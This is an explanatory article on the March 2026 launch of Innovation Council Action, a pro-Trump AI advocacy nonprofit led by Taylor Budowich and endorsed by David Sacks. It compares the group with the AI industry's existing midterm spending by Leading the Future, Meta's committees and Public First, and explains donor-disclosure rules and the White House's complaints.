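# Why Trump allies launched Innovation Council Action when the AI industry was already spending on the 2026 elections

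## What was announced in March 2026, and by whom?

Innovation Council Action is an American nonprofit that campaigns for President Donald Trump's policies on artificial intelligence (AI). It launched publicly on Sunday 29 March 2026, seven months before national elections, and said it would spend at least $100 million that year. Its public leader is Taylor Budowich, a political operative who was a White House deputy chief of staff until September 2025. David Sacks, a technology investor who had led Trump's AI policy at the White House, endorsed the group at its launch. AI companies and their executives had already committed nearly $200 million to the same elections, according to the Popular Information newsletter article *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*.

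The elections were the midterms of 3 November 2026, held halfway through the president's four-year term to elect Congress, the national legislature. Every two years, voters fill all 435 seats in the House of Representatives and about a third of the 100 in the Senate. Trump was not on the ballot, but a president whose party loses either chamber struggles to get his bills passed. NBC News reported in October 2025, in *'Slap in the face'*, that Democrats needed to flip just three Republican seats to take the House.

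Before November, each party chooses its candidates, usually through a primary, an election among the party's own contenders. States hold their primaries on different dates from March onwards. In a safe seat, which one party is almost certain to win, that party's primary in effect picks the member of Congress. Fewer people vote in primaries, so outside money can have more effect there. Illinois had already held its primary when Innovation Council Action went public.

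### What the group said, and what reporters added

The group promised at least $100 million for its activities during the year (The New York Times, 2026, *New Political Group to Push Trump’s A.I. Agenda in Midterms*). Budowich said in a statement to Fox News that the organisation existed so that Trump would not have to fight alone for American leadership in AI. "The cavalry is coming," he said, to back policymakers who stood with the president and to hold the others accountable. He told Bloomberg that he did not plan to name the contributors (Birnbaum, 2026, *Group plans $100 million Midterm effort to back Trump AI agenda*).

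Most of the practical detail came from journalists. Axios, a Washington news site, broke the story, and other outlets repeated or added to its account. They reported that the group had opened an office in the capital, had been raising money since late 2025 and was preparing a scorecard of how far members of Congress supported Trump's AI agenda. A super PAC, a committee that can spend without limit on elections, was only expected at this stage. The New York Times called it "likely" and treated it as part of the $100 million effort.

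Reporters also differed a little on whom the money would help. For Fox News, Macias (2026), in *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*, wrote that the group would support candidates who favoured deregulation and oppose those who wanted stricter rules. Budowich's own test was whether a politician stood with the president. The two tests give the same result for most Republicans, but different results for a Democrat who wants light regulation of AI and otherwise opposes Trump, or a Republican who backs Trump but wants to keep a state's AI law.

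The group's plans included a major advocacy push for guidelines that the White House had published earlier in March, according to The New York Times. The guidelines sought to block state laws regulating AI. This is known as preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. If Congress passed a preemptive AI law, companies would follow one national set of rules, and states such as California and New York could no longer enforce their own where the federal law applied.

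Trump had signed an executive order against state AI rules in December 2025. But an executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself cancel a state statute, so broad preemption of state laws requires an act of Congress. Trump's main budget bill in 2025 included a ten-year ban on new state AI regulations, but Congress removed it before final passage, NBC News reported. According to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, congressional Republicans have made several such attempts, and all have failed. A group that wanted preemption therefore had a reason to care who sat in the next Congress.

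Birnbaum noted that a Quinnipiac poll released on 30 March, the day after the launch, found that more than half of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good.

### What $100 million could pay for

Fox News put "$100M midterm spending" in its headline, and Bloomberg wrote of a $100 million campaign during the midterms. The New York Times used broader wording that covered everything the group did in 2026, from advertising for the White House guidelines to helping candidates. The difference matters because of the group's legal form and because American law treats spending on policy advertising differently from spending to help candidates.

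Innovation Council Action is a "social welfare" organisation under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. It may campaign on issues without limit. Transformer's June 2026 article *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* explains that the group may also try to influence elections, as long as this is not most of its work. The group does not have to publish the names of its donors, so journalists often call such organisations "dark money" groups.

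A super PAC operates under nearly the opposite rules and can work entirely on elections. According to FactCheck.org's profile of one super PAC, *MAGA Inc*, such a committee advocates the election or defeat of federal candidates. It can accept contributions of any size, but it must disclose its donors and may not coordinate with candidates, campaigns or parties.

Political operations often run both a super PAC and a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, and the nonprofit can give money to the super PAC. The super PAC must report the gift, but its filing names only the nonprofit, not the nonprofit's donors. If the nonprofit buys campaign advertisements itself, it must report the purchase to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that collects records of spending on federal elections. Voters may therefore learn how much money a 501(c)(4) spent on a race without learning who provided it.

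These rules roughly limited how much of the $100 million promised at launch could go to influencing elections. If Innovation Council Action had spent it all through the nonprofit, the share would have been somewhat less than half. To put most of the money behind candidates, the group would have needed donors willing to give directly to a super PAC under their own names, and on 29 March the super PAC was still only planned.

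No one showed that the $100 million existed. A 501(c)(4) doesn't have to reveal how much it has raised or spent until it files its annual return with the Internal Revenue Service. The coverage established that fundraising had been under way for some months but gave no total. Transformer later described the $100 million war chest as "claimed," which accurately reflects what was public in March.

The source of the money was equally uncertain. Popular Information wrote that the AI industry had "tapped" Budowich to lead the group and had given him its money, but the same article acknowledged that there was no information about the donors. The industry is a likely source, given the group's focus and Sacks's connections, though at the launch this was an inference.

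### Taylor Budowich

Budowich had spent years in Trump's political organisation and knew both legal forms well. He was a senior adviser to the 2020 re-election campaign and chief of staff to the president's eldest son, Donald Trump Jr., and later became Trump's spokesman. In 2022 he took charge of MAGA Inc., a super PAC that Trump's allies set up six weeks before that year's midterms and that spent $19.1 million on them. He also founded Securing American Greatness, a nonprofit that worked alongside it and kept its donors private. The two organisations raised and spent more than $600 million during the 2024 campaign, according to the Washington Examiner's *Top White House aide Budowich to leave Trump administration*. That operation was several times larger than the one he announced in 2026.

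Popular Information reported that Budowich directed more than $200,000, through a nonprofit, into advertisements to build the crowd in Washington on 6 January 2021, the day Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol. He sued the congressional committee investigating the attack to keep his bank records private, and lost. Investigators then traced the money to Julie Jenkins Fancelli, an heir to the Publix supermarket fortune.

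After Trump won the 2024 election, Budowich served in the White House as Deputy Chief of Staff for Communications and Public Liaison and as Cabinet Secretary (White House, 2025). He oversaw the offices that dealt with the press, outside groups and the heads of government departments. In September 2025 the White House confirmed that he would leave for the private sector at the end of the month. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Vice President JD Vance praised him when he left, so there is no public sign of a rift. Six months later he was speaking for Innovation Council Action.

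Hoodline's *D.C. Power Players Plot $100 Million War Chest For Trump’s AI Agenda* (2026) cites The New York Times as reporting that Innovation Council Action grew out of conversations between Sacks and Budowich in the summer of 2025. If that is right, both men were still working in the White House at the time. The detail deserves some caution, because Hoodline labels the article as AI-assisted and it summarizes other outlets' work. It is more certain that the group filed its incorporation papers in Utah before the end of 2025.

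### What was David Sacks's job on 29 March?

Sacks is a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures in 2017. *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024) reported his appointment in December 2024. ("Czar" is Washington slang for an official who coordinates policy on one subject across the government.) He was able to keep his position at Craft because he joined the White House as a special government employee, a category for people who serve part-time. The law limits them to 130 days of work in any 12 months.

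Sources disagree about his White House role at the time of the launch. Fox News called him a "White House AI advisor", The New York Times "a White House official", and Bloomberg an AI adviser to the president. Popular Information said he had recently stepped down. More than two weeks later, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) still called him a "White House adviser".

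The confusion began the week before. On Wednesday 25 March, Trump named the first members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of mostly business leaders and scientists. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) named Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, as co-chairs and mentioned no other post for Sacks. The next day, Sacks told Bloomberg Television that his time as a special government employee had run out. Bose, reporting on the interview for Reuters, wrote that Sacks was stepping down as czar. Mitchell (2026) reported in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* that an administration official had confirmed this to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site.

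The one contrary account is Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*, which cites an unnamed senior adviser to the president as saying that Sacks would keep the czar role and take on wider duties. But the adviser's actual words were that Sacks "will always be" Trump's AI and crypto czar, which sounds more like a compliment than a description of a post. Fox Business also wrote that Trump had created the council by executive order that Wednesday, but the order dates from January 2025.

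That order may explain some of the confusion, because it reserves one of the two co-chair seats for the "Special Advisor for AI & Crypto", the formal name for Sacks's White House job (Federal Register, 2025). Readers would assume that a co-chair still held that job.

Sacks's own statement and the official's confirmation outweigh the anonymous remark. So on 29 March he was co-chair of an unpaid advisory council, and he had given up the czar's post three days earlier. Bloomberg's description of him as "AI adviser to the president" fits best. He told Bloomberg Television that he would keep helping to advance Trump's AI framework.

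Sacks endorsed the group, saying it would play "a critical role" in advancing the agenda of Trump and "this administration", and added: "We welcome its support." The "we" reads as if he were speaking for the government, although his new post only gave him the power to advise it. Neither Macias nor Birnbaum reported a statement from Trump himself. Sacks also had ties to the group beyond his endorsement. In November 2026, Hashim reported in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* that two of the group's three listed directors were senior executives at Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures.

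### An industry that already had its own groups

Innovation Council Action differed little on policy from the organisations already in the field. Leading the Future, a super PAC network launched in August 2025 with $100 million in backing, aimed to help AI-friendly politicians in both parties. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, said its positions would mostly match those of Sacks. It soon added a nonprofit, Build American AI, which, like Innovation Council Action, does not have to disclose its donors. The nonprofit was set up to argue for federal rules in place of differing state ones. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) pointed out that this position mirrored Trump's. Meta, the owner of Facebook, was funding other super PACs to fight state AI bills and support friendly candidates.

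A donor who wanted light national rules for AI and an end to state laws could therefore already give openly to a super PAC or privately to a nonprofit. Both groups had started months earlier, in time for the first primaries. That leaves the question of why Trump's allies built another organisation and asked for another $100 million to pursue much the same policy.

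## What made up the nearly $200 million already committed?

The amounts Popular Information's article gives for two networks add up to more than $190 million, which fits its figure of "nearly $200 million". Leading the Future had raised more than $125 million, and Meta had given $45 million to a super PAC for state races around the country and $20 million to another for California. Popular Information did not show how it reached its figure and may have calculated it differently.

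The article leaves out Anthropic, an AI company that gave $20 million in February 2026 to the nonprofit behind Public First. That gift would bring the total to $210 million, above the "nearly $200 million" reported, so the article probably counted only the donors who wanted light regulation. *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* (2026), an unsigned online tracker, included Public First and reported that the three networks had raised more than $200 million by 6 March.

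Anthropic gave its money to a group that wanted states to keep their AI laws. The $190 million came from donors who agreed with Trump on that issue, but his allies complained about how the donors spent it.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future accounts for about two thirds of the $190 million. Republican consultant Zac Moffatt and Democratic consultant Josh Vlasto run it. Moffatt co-founded Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, and Vlasto worked for Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and former New York governor Andrew Cuomo. The network planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, according to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

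Large donations go to a central super PAC, which passes some of the money to two others. Think Big spends on Democratic contests and American Mission on Republican ones. Each received $5 million from the central super PAC in 2025 and, as Axios reported, another $5 million in the first quarter of 2026. With separate groups, the network can tailor its messages to each party's voters. The Texas Tribune described an American Mission advertisement that promoted Chris Gober, a congressional candidate, as a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior" and never mentioned artificial intelligence.

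Nearly all the money in the first federal filing came from four people. NOTUS, a Washington news site, reported that the central super PAC raised $50.3 million in 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gave $12.5 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna also gave $12.5 million each. Smaller sums went directly to the party arms. The investor Ron Conway gave Think Big $500,000, and a company of Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data firm Palantir, gave American Mission $250,000. Perplexity, an AI search company, also donated.

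Spending by the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, is harder to trace. Its director, Nathan Leamer, is a former Targeted Victory executive. In 2025 a person familiar with its plans told Axios that it would spend at least $10 million on advertising by spring 2026. Such a nonprofit can run "issue ads" that criticise a named candidate's record on AI. NOTUS explained that if the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the nonprofit only has to file its annual tax return.

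Some of the same donors also gave directly to Trump's side, and the $190 million does not include that money. Schouten reported in *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile* that Brockman gave $25 million to MAGA Inc in September 2025, almost a quarter of what the pro-Trump super PAC raised in the second half of that year. Popular Information attributed the gift to Brockman and his wife together. The couple gave the same amount to Leading the Future in the same period.

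### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future's founders hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake put $200 million into the 2024 elections, according to the article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office posted. The two groups share funders and staff. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $70 million to crypto super PACs in the 2024 cycle, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. Vlasto is also a Fairshake spokesman.

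*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes a method in which an industry gathers a very large fund, spends part of it on allies and possible allies in both parties, and uses the rest to punish candidates who favour regulation it dislikes. Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat who lost California's 2024 Senate primary. It also helped unseat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who was sceptical of crypto.

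An industry has practical reasons to support both parties. It can't know who will control Congress, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, more than either party held in 2026. A federal law overriding state AI rules would therefore normally need some Democratic votes. A donor whose priority is that law will fund friendly Democrats for Congress, even if he also gives to Trump.

The attacks are meant for a wider audience than the voters in one district. Molly White, a technology critic, told The New York Times that the spending was about "sending a message to other politicians", Barrientos reported in *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms*. Ian Vandewalker, a Brennan Center expert on money in politics, similarly told The Texas Tribune that members of Congress may fear angering an industry that has just spent heavily and will probably do so again. Brian Roberts, a professor of government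 at the University of Texas at Austin, saw a simpler strategy in Texas, where the AI groups were helping candidates who already agreed with them. He said the aim was "to elect kindred spirits". Leading the Future used both strategies, backing like-minded candidates in Texas and attacking an opponent in New York.

If the fund is partly meant to frighten politicians, its announced size matters, because a member of Congress who believes $125 million is available may change position before anyone spends any of it. This gives political groups a reason to publicise the largest total they can defend, so the figure is worth checking against the filings.

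As part of the crypto campaign, an organisation called Stand With Crypto also scored candidates on their support for the industry. Build American AI later sent out a questionnaire on AI policy, and Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* suggested the group might be planning similar scores.

### Meta's committees

Meta put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project, a super PAC for races around the country, and $20 million into Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. It later added Forge the Future, which supports Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow, which supports Democrats. Popular Information, citing The New York Times, wrote that the national super PAC would probably fund both, so their budgets shouldn't be added to the $65 million.

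Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) listed $45 million for the national super PAC and then $65 million for the two newer committees. The $65 million is almost certainly Meta's total, because its national and Californian gifts add up to exactly that amount. Adding the two listed figures would wrongly give $110 million, even before counting California. Macias also used $65 million, but attributed it to a single super PAC.

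Meta wanted to influence state governments more than Congress. The Texas Tribune reported that a Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on state-level primaries in Texas, including races for the legislature and comptroller, the state's chief financial officer. Meta owns data centre campuses in Texas, where officials have clashed over whether to regulate data centres. In Illinois, Meta gave Making Our Tomorrow $750,000 in February.

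About a third of the $190 million was therefore meant mainly for state contests. Those are part of the 2026 elections, so Popular Information's wording is accurate, but the winners cannot pass a federal AI law or vote on who controls the House.

### Public First and Anthropic's $20 million

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to counter Leading the Future. Its structure is similar but centres on a nonprofit, Public First Action. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First PAC works with both parties. The network wants safety standards and transparency rules for AI companies and opposes preemption.

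Anthropic announced its donation on 12 February. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented it as election money. Sledge, however, reported that Anthropic had barred the nonprofit from spending the donation on elections. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post introducing a website for voters, described the $20 million as restricted to education and public awareness. On a strict definition, then, Anthropic's donation does not belong in a total of election spending.

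The restriction probably matters less than it seems to. Anthropic's money can pay for public education, which frees other donations for campaigns. The money may even let Public First Action spend more on elections, because the limit on a 501(c)(4)'s election work rises with its education budget.

Most of the network's other money has no publicly known source. Shaw (2026), in *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor*, put Public First Action's total at $50 million or more and reported that Anthropic was the only donor the group had disclosed. That leaves about $30 million from undisclosed donors. Some of them may work in AI, but outsiders can't tell, so counting the whole $50 million as "AI industry" money would be a guess.

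In its early races, Public First backed candidates of both parties. According to Axios, it spent about $1.6 million in the first quarter on Valerie Foushee, a Democratic House member from North Carolina. In Texas it spent almost $480,000 on the Republican Carlos De La Cruz, about $234,000 on the Republican Alex Mealer and close to $150,000 on the Democrat Colin Allred. Although Public First is on the pro-regulation side, Mealer told The Texas Tribune that she looked forward to helping turn Trump's AI framework into law.

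### Why do the published totals differ?

Within days of Innovation Council Action's launch, published reports gave three different figures for Leading the Future. Macias wrote that it had reported raising $50 million, which matches what its central super PAC had received and declared to the FEC by the end of 2025. Birnbaum wrote that it had pledged to spend more than $100 million. Popular Information reported that it had raised over $125 million, the total the network itself announced. That total also covers its nonprofit, and outsiders cannot fully check it.

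| Network | Announced or committed | Documented receipts | Spent by early or mid-March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | More than $125 million | $50.3 million by 31 December 2025 | $7.7 million from Popular Information's figures; $11.3 million in *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* |
| Meta's committees | $65 million | $65 million, as Popular Information reported Meta's gifts | $1.6 million |
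| Public First | About $50 million raised, with a target of $75 million | $20 million, from Anthropic | $3.0 million |

Part of the $75 million difference between Leading the Future's announcement and its filing was probably in the nonprofit. The network said it had $70 million in hand at the start of 2026, while Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) put the super PACs' combined cash at $49.6 million. The remaining $20 million or so would have been held by Build American AI or another body that does not report to the FEC.

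Unpaid pledges probably explain much of the rest. Andreessen and Horowitz had pledged $50 million, according to the Brennan Center, but they paid only $25 million in 2025. They and their firm paid another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. Yet the network's announced total rose by less than that over those months, from "more than $125 million" to "more than $140 million." The simplest explanation is that the network had already counted some of the new money as raised. The announced totals are rounded minimums, so this is an inference, but it fits the donors' payments.

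Later figures were still below the "nearly $200 million" cited six months before the last of them. In June 2026 WYSU (2026), a public radio station, carried a report that Leading the Future had raised more than $75 million, about the sum of the super PAC's 2025 receipts and the first-quarter gifts. On 29 September, *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), from the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center, put the industry's gifts to its super PACs and nonprofits at over $180 million, including Anthropic's.

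Quartz cited a different count from the New York Times, which put spending by AI firms, executives and related entities on federal elections in 2025 at $83 million. That figure excludes state races and other years. If it includes both the $50 million that the four main donors gave Leading the Future and Brockman's gift to MAGA Inc, those contributions make up $75 million of it.

The networks had spent far less than any of these totals. *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* recorded $15.9 million in spending for or against candidates by 6 March, about 8 percent of the $200 million it said the three networks had raised. It warned that it could not capture all spending, since nonprofits' spending may take months to appear. Even so, when Budowich announced his group at the end of March, most of the industry's money was still available for the autumn.

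### Where Leading the Future's money had gone by mid-March

In January, Leading the Future told NOTUS that it had entered only two congressional races. It was supporting Gober, a lawyer for Elon Musk, in a Texas district that a Republican was leaving. It was opposing Alex Bores, a Democratic New York state legislator who had written one of the first state AI safety laws, in the race for an open House seat in Manhattan.

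By mid-March, according to Popular Information, the network had spent about $2.9 million supporting Republicans, $2.5 million supporting Democrats and $2.3 million attacking Bores. The total is $7.7 million:

| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Republicans | $2.9 million | 38% |
| Supporting Democrats | $2.5 million | 32% |
| Opposing Alex Bores | $2.3 million | 30% |

Of the money the network spent supporting candidates, 54 percent went to Republicans and 46 percent to Democrats. Think Big began its attack on Bores in late 2025, spending $118,350 in a week. By 16 March the total had passed $2.2 million, ABC News reported from FEC filings. That was almost as much as the network had spent supporting all Democrats combined.

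Most of the Republican money went to Texas. American Mission spent roughly $2.2 million on four candidates there, according to combined figures from the Texas Tribune and the tracker. The largest share, almost $1 million, went toward Gober's race. All four were running for open seats, where a well-funded newcomer had a better chance because no incumbent was on the ballot.

The tracker's total for Leading the Future was higher, at $11.3 million, even though its data stopped about a week earlier. The difference seems to be in spending on Republicans. After subtracting what Public First and Meta are known to have spent, the tracker's party totals leave about $2.5 million from Leading the Future for Democrats, the same as in Popular Information, but nearly $7 million for Republicans. The difference may come from Florida, where the network had pledged $5 million to help Byron Donalds, a Republican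 congressman, run for governor. This is a guess, because the tracker's makers did not list Florida among their sources of state filings. Adding the whole pledge to Popular Information's figures would raise the Republican share from 38 to 62 percent.

Popular Information named two Democrats as recipients, Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean. Both were running in Illinois districts that Republicans had little chance of winning, and Jackson lost his primary. Bores's Manhattan district is also safely Democratic. The $4.8 million that Leading the Future spent in Democratic contests could therefore affect which Democrats reached Congress, but Republicans were unlikely to lose a seat because of it.

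## Why did the existing spending annoy Trump's side?

The White House's displeasure with Leading the Future became public on 24 October 2025, two months after the network launched and five months before Innovation Council Action did. NBC News reported that officials were frustrated by the network's plan to support friendly candidates in both parties, because it could help Democrats win back Congress. They also objected to its co-leader Josh Vlasto because he had once been Chuck Schumer's press secretary.

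Trump's side and Leading the Future largely agreed on AI policy. The network had not yet filed a financial report, and it did not name its first target, Alex Bores, until November, so the complaint was about who ran it and what it might do.

### Who made the complaint?

Two people spoke to NBC anonymously. One, a White House official "familiar with Trump's thinking", said the network had not consulted the White House before it launched. The official said that a group run by "Schumer acolytes" would not get the president's blessing, and that its donors should "think twice about getting on the wrong side of Trump world". The official added, "We are carefully monitoring who is involved." NBC described this as a threat to the donors.

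NBC identified the other source only as a person familiar with the White House's thinking, so the source may not have worked in government. This person called it "inexplicable" that any company would pay for "a Schumer-operative who is working against President Trump to elect Democrats". The same person used the phrase "slap in the face", which NBC put in its headline.

The official's remarks are good evidence that someone in the White House wanted to warn donors, but weaker evidence of what Trump himself thought, since NBC did not quote him. Some retellings did not make that distinction. AlterNet's *'On the wrong side'* said that the network had angered the president, but the article relied on the same two anonymous sources and added no reporting of its own.

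Later accounts also seem to rely on NBC's article. Transformer cited it in June 2026. Popular Information wrote at the end of March that Trump's allies were "reportedly irked", without saying who had reported it, but NBC's headline also uses the word "irked". If NBC was the source, Popular Information exaggerated the complaint in two ways. It applied the criticism that NBC's sources made of one network to the whole of the nearly $200 million, including Meta's share. It also turned their objection to money that might help Democrats into a much larger demand, that the funds be spent "exclusively" on Trump's agenda.

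The friction may predate October. According to Hoodline's summary of The New York Times, Sacks and Budowich were already discussing their own project in the summer of 2025. If the summary is accurate, they did not get the idea from NBC's article, although annoyance at Leading the Future's launch in August could still have encouraged them.

Donors had reason to take the warning seriously, because the White House could withhold the favours it had been granting the technology industry. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that the administration had rolled back regulations, awarded huge contracts, partly shielded companies from tariffs and helped broker deals in the Middle East. NBC's second source appealed to gratitude, saying that AI had "no better ally" than Trump.

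### Why the industry and the president wanted different things

The industry mainly wanted a lasting federal law on AI. A new president can revoke an executive order alone, but a statute stands until Congress changes it. If one party passes the law without the other, the other has a reason to repeal it when it next wins a majority. Companies that plan their investments years ahead therefore benefit from having supporters in both parties. A bill also normally needs Democratic votes to pass the Senate.

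The industry could not count on Republicans either, so electing more of them would not necessarily produce more votes for preemption. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, recalled that all but one Republican senator had joined the Democrats to oppose a ban on state AI regulation. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of the House, wrote that states must keep the right to make their own AI laws.

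Trump needed his party to hold its House majority. A Democrat who agrees with him about AI will still normally vote for a Democratic Speaker of the House. The majority party also runs the committees, which can demand documents and testimony from the administration. NBC noted that a Democratic House would have much more power to slow Trump's agenda and to investigate him and his allies.

If both candidates in a close district race promised to vote for preemption, the industry would get that vote whoever won. It could support the Democrat without giving up anything on that issue, and it might gain a grateful member of Congress. But if the Democrat won, the president could lose a seat he needs.

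Suppose Republicans hold six such districts, and Leading the Future backs the Republican in three and the Democrat in the other three. If all six of its candidates win, the industry has six votes for preemption, as many as if Republicans had kept every seat. But Democrats have gained three seats, which is all they needed in October 2025 to take the House.

The candidates' views on preemption can change the industry's choice in a general election, but they rarely change the president's:

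| Who favours preemption? | Industry's preferred winner | President's preferred winner |
|---|---|---|
| Only the Republican | Republican | Republican |
| Only the Democrat | Democrat | Republican |
| Both | Either one | Republican |
| Neither | No preference on this issue | Republican |

This is a simplification, because control of the House matters to the industry too. A Democratic Speaker could keep a preemption bill off the floor even if enough members supported it, so an AI company might prefer a Republican House. But preemption had already failed in a Congress that Republicans controlled, so donors could reasonably doubt that a majority alone was worth their whole budget.

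Donors also give to likely winners so that those politicians will listen to them once in office. Aubrey Jewett, a political scientist at the University of Central Florida, told Insurance Journal (*Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump's Governor Pick*, 2026) that interest groups want "access and influence with who they think is going to be elected". This makes the conflict worse in a bad year for the president's party, because donors have more reason to give to Democrats as their chances improve, just when the president most needs the money for Republicans.

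Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser and a critic of the AI industry, predicted to Axios in late 2025 that the "tech bros" would be "the first to jump ship" once the midterm fight turned ugly. His prediction was partly an attempt to turn Trump against the industry, but the incentive he described was real.

### Had the money helped Democrats take seats?

The Democrats whom Leading the Future had supported or attacked by mid-March 2026 were running in safe Democratic districts, so this spending was unlikely to bring their party closer to a majority.

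The network's Republican money went mostly to primaries in Texas and did little to protect the House majority either. Trump's side could fairly say that the spending had not helped, but it could not yet show that the spending had hurt Republicans' chances of keeping the House.

The White House official, however, was warning about future spending. By mid-March the network had spent only a small part of the $125 million it had announced and could still put the rest into contested seats. By August, much as Trump's side had feared, Leading the Future was supporting a Democratic incumbent in South Florida, Jared Moskowitz, according to Insurance Journal. He had won his previous election by only about five percentage points, and Public First was backing one of the Republicans hoping to run against him.

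Democrats won the House in November by far more than AI money in a few districts could explain. PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026) reported their largest majority since 1992, at least 40 seats above the 218 needed for control. In *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years* (2026), CBS News expected the change to set up a clash with the administration over oversight, which NBC had said was at stake. Nobody in October 2025 could have known the margin would be so wide. Democrats were then three seats short, so it was reasonable for the White House to worry about a handful of races.

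The complaint about Vlasto was less fair. Calling the network's leaders "Schumer acolytes" ignored Vlasto's Republican partner, Zac Moffatt. Vlasto also worked for Fairshake, the crypto super PAC. Weigel wrote that Republicans had thanked it for beating Democrats in 2024. Vlasto had once worked for Schumer, but his recent work hardly suggested that he put his party first.

It was also misleading to speak of what a "company" was paying for. Some firms had contributed, but about half of Leading the Future's money in 2025 came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had given nothing to any super PAC, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that it neither directed Leading the Future's activities nor had any view into them. The White House could still treat Brockman as a representative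 of OpenAI, and a warning to him might well worry his colleagues.

### What AI donors gave to Trump's own committees

The Brockmans still supported Trump, giving MAGA Inc $25 million, the same amount they gave Leading the Future. NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging* reported that Greg Brockman's largest federal contribution before these donations was $2,700 to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign in 2016.

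Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI's Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) described MAGA Inc's new money as a boost to Republican efforts to keep Congress. Half of the Brockmans' giving therefore supported Republican control of Congress, but the White House feared that the other half would prevent it.

The Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026) dated the Brockmans' $25 million gift to MAGA Inc to September, the month before the warning in NBC's October article. Journalists reported the gift only around New Year, after the super PAC had filed its accounts. If the official who spoke to NBC already knew about the gift, then the official objected to the Brockmans funding a bipartisan group even though they had given $25 million to support Trump. If the official did not know, knowing about it might have softened the warning. No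 published account establishes whether the official knew.

Other donors also gave to both sides. NOTUS found in MAGA Inc's filings that Marc Andreessen gave the group $3 million in the first half of 2025. With the Brockmans' gift, that makes $28 million, about 11 times the $2.5 million that Leading the Future had spent supporting Democrats by mid-March. Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had both given millions to a pro-Trump super PAC in 2024. The chip maker AMD, which was not a known donor to Leading the Future, gave MAGA Inc $1 million.

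The fund for Trump's January 2025 inauguration raised a record $245 million. The Brennan Center reported that AI donors, including OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, had given millions to the fund and to MAGA Inc. Meta gave $1 million to the inauguration, according to Popular Information.

Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry first used these gifts to influence the incoming administration, saw "returns" in policy and then turned to Congress, where it backed sympathetic candidates of either party. The order of events fits that argument, but it is harder to show that the gifts produced the policies, because Trump had other reasons to favour fast AI development, including competition with China and an economy that was weak outside the AI boom. Campaign Legal Center also has a stake in the argument, because it campaigns for tighter rules on political money.

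Trump's side also had plenty of money. MAGA Inc held nearly $200 million in mid-2025 and more than $304 million at the start of 2026. The Brennan Center found that, as of early February, MAGA Inc's only spending on a candidate since the 2024 election was $1.7 million for Matt Van Epps, a Republican who won a special election in Tennessee.

Control over the money is a better explanation for the annoyance. Trump's associates decide how MAGA Inc spends its donations, while Moffatt and Vlasto decide for Leading the Future. This would also explain why the official complained that nobody had consulted the White House. The explanation is an inference from the accounts and that remark, and neither of NBC's sources put it this way.

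Even Trump's allies did not put all the money they controlled into close races. In September 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that MAGA Inc planned nationwide advertisements with clips of Trump talking about tax breaks and lower prices. He had told advisers to promote his record, at a time when polls put his approval in the mid-30s. "Like, they think he's popular or something," one Republican ad maker said. Trump evidently wanted to publicize his achievements as well as win a Republican House, and a network devoted to AI policy had little reason to pay for the publicity.

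### The $5 million pledge to Byron Donalds

In early February 2026, Leading the Future promised about $5 million to help Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman whom Trump had endorsed for governor of Florida. He was the first candidate for governor the network had supported. Popular Information later wrote that the pledge was "reportedly an effort to solidify its relationship with the White House", but it named no source.

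The best evidence for that reading is in NBC News' *Super PAC backed by AI titans pledges $5 million* (2026). An unnamed person familiar with the relationship said that the network had "made efforts to work with Trump's outside political advisors" in support of the president's AI action plan. The person also said that tensions had cooled a bit since October. But the published remarks did not mention Donalds, so readers have to infer the connection.

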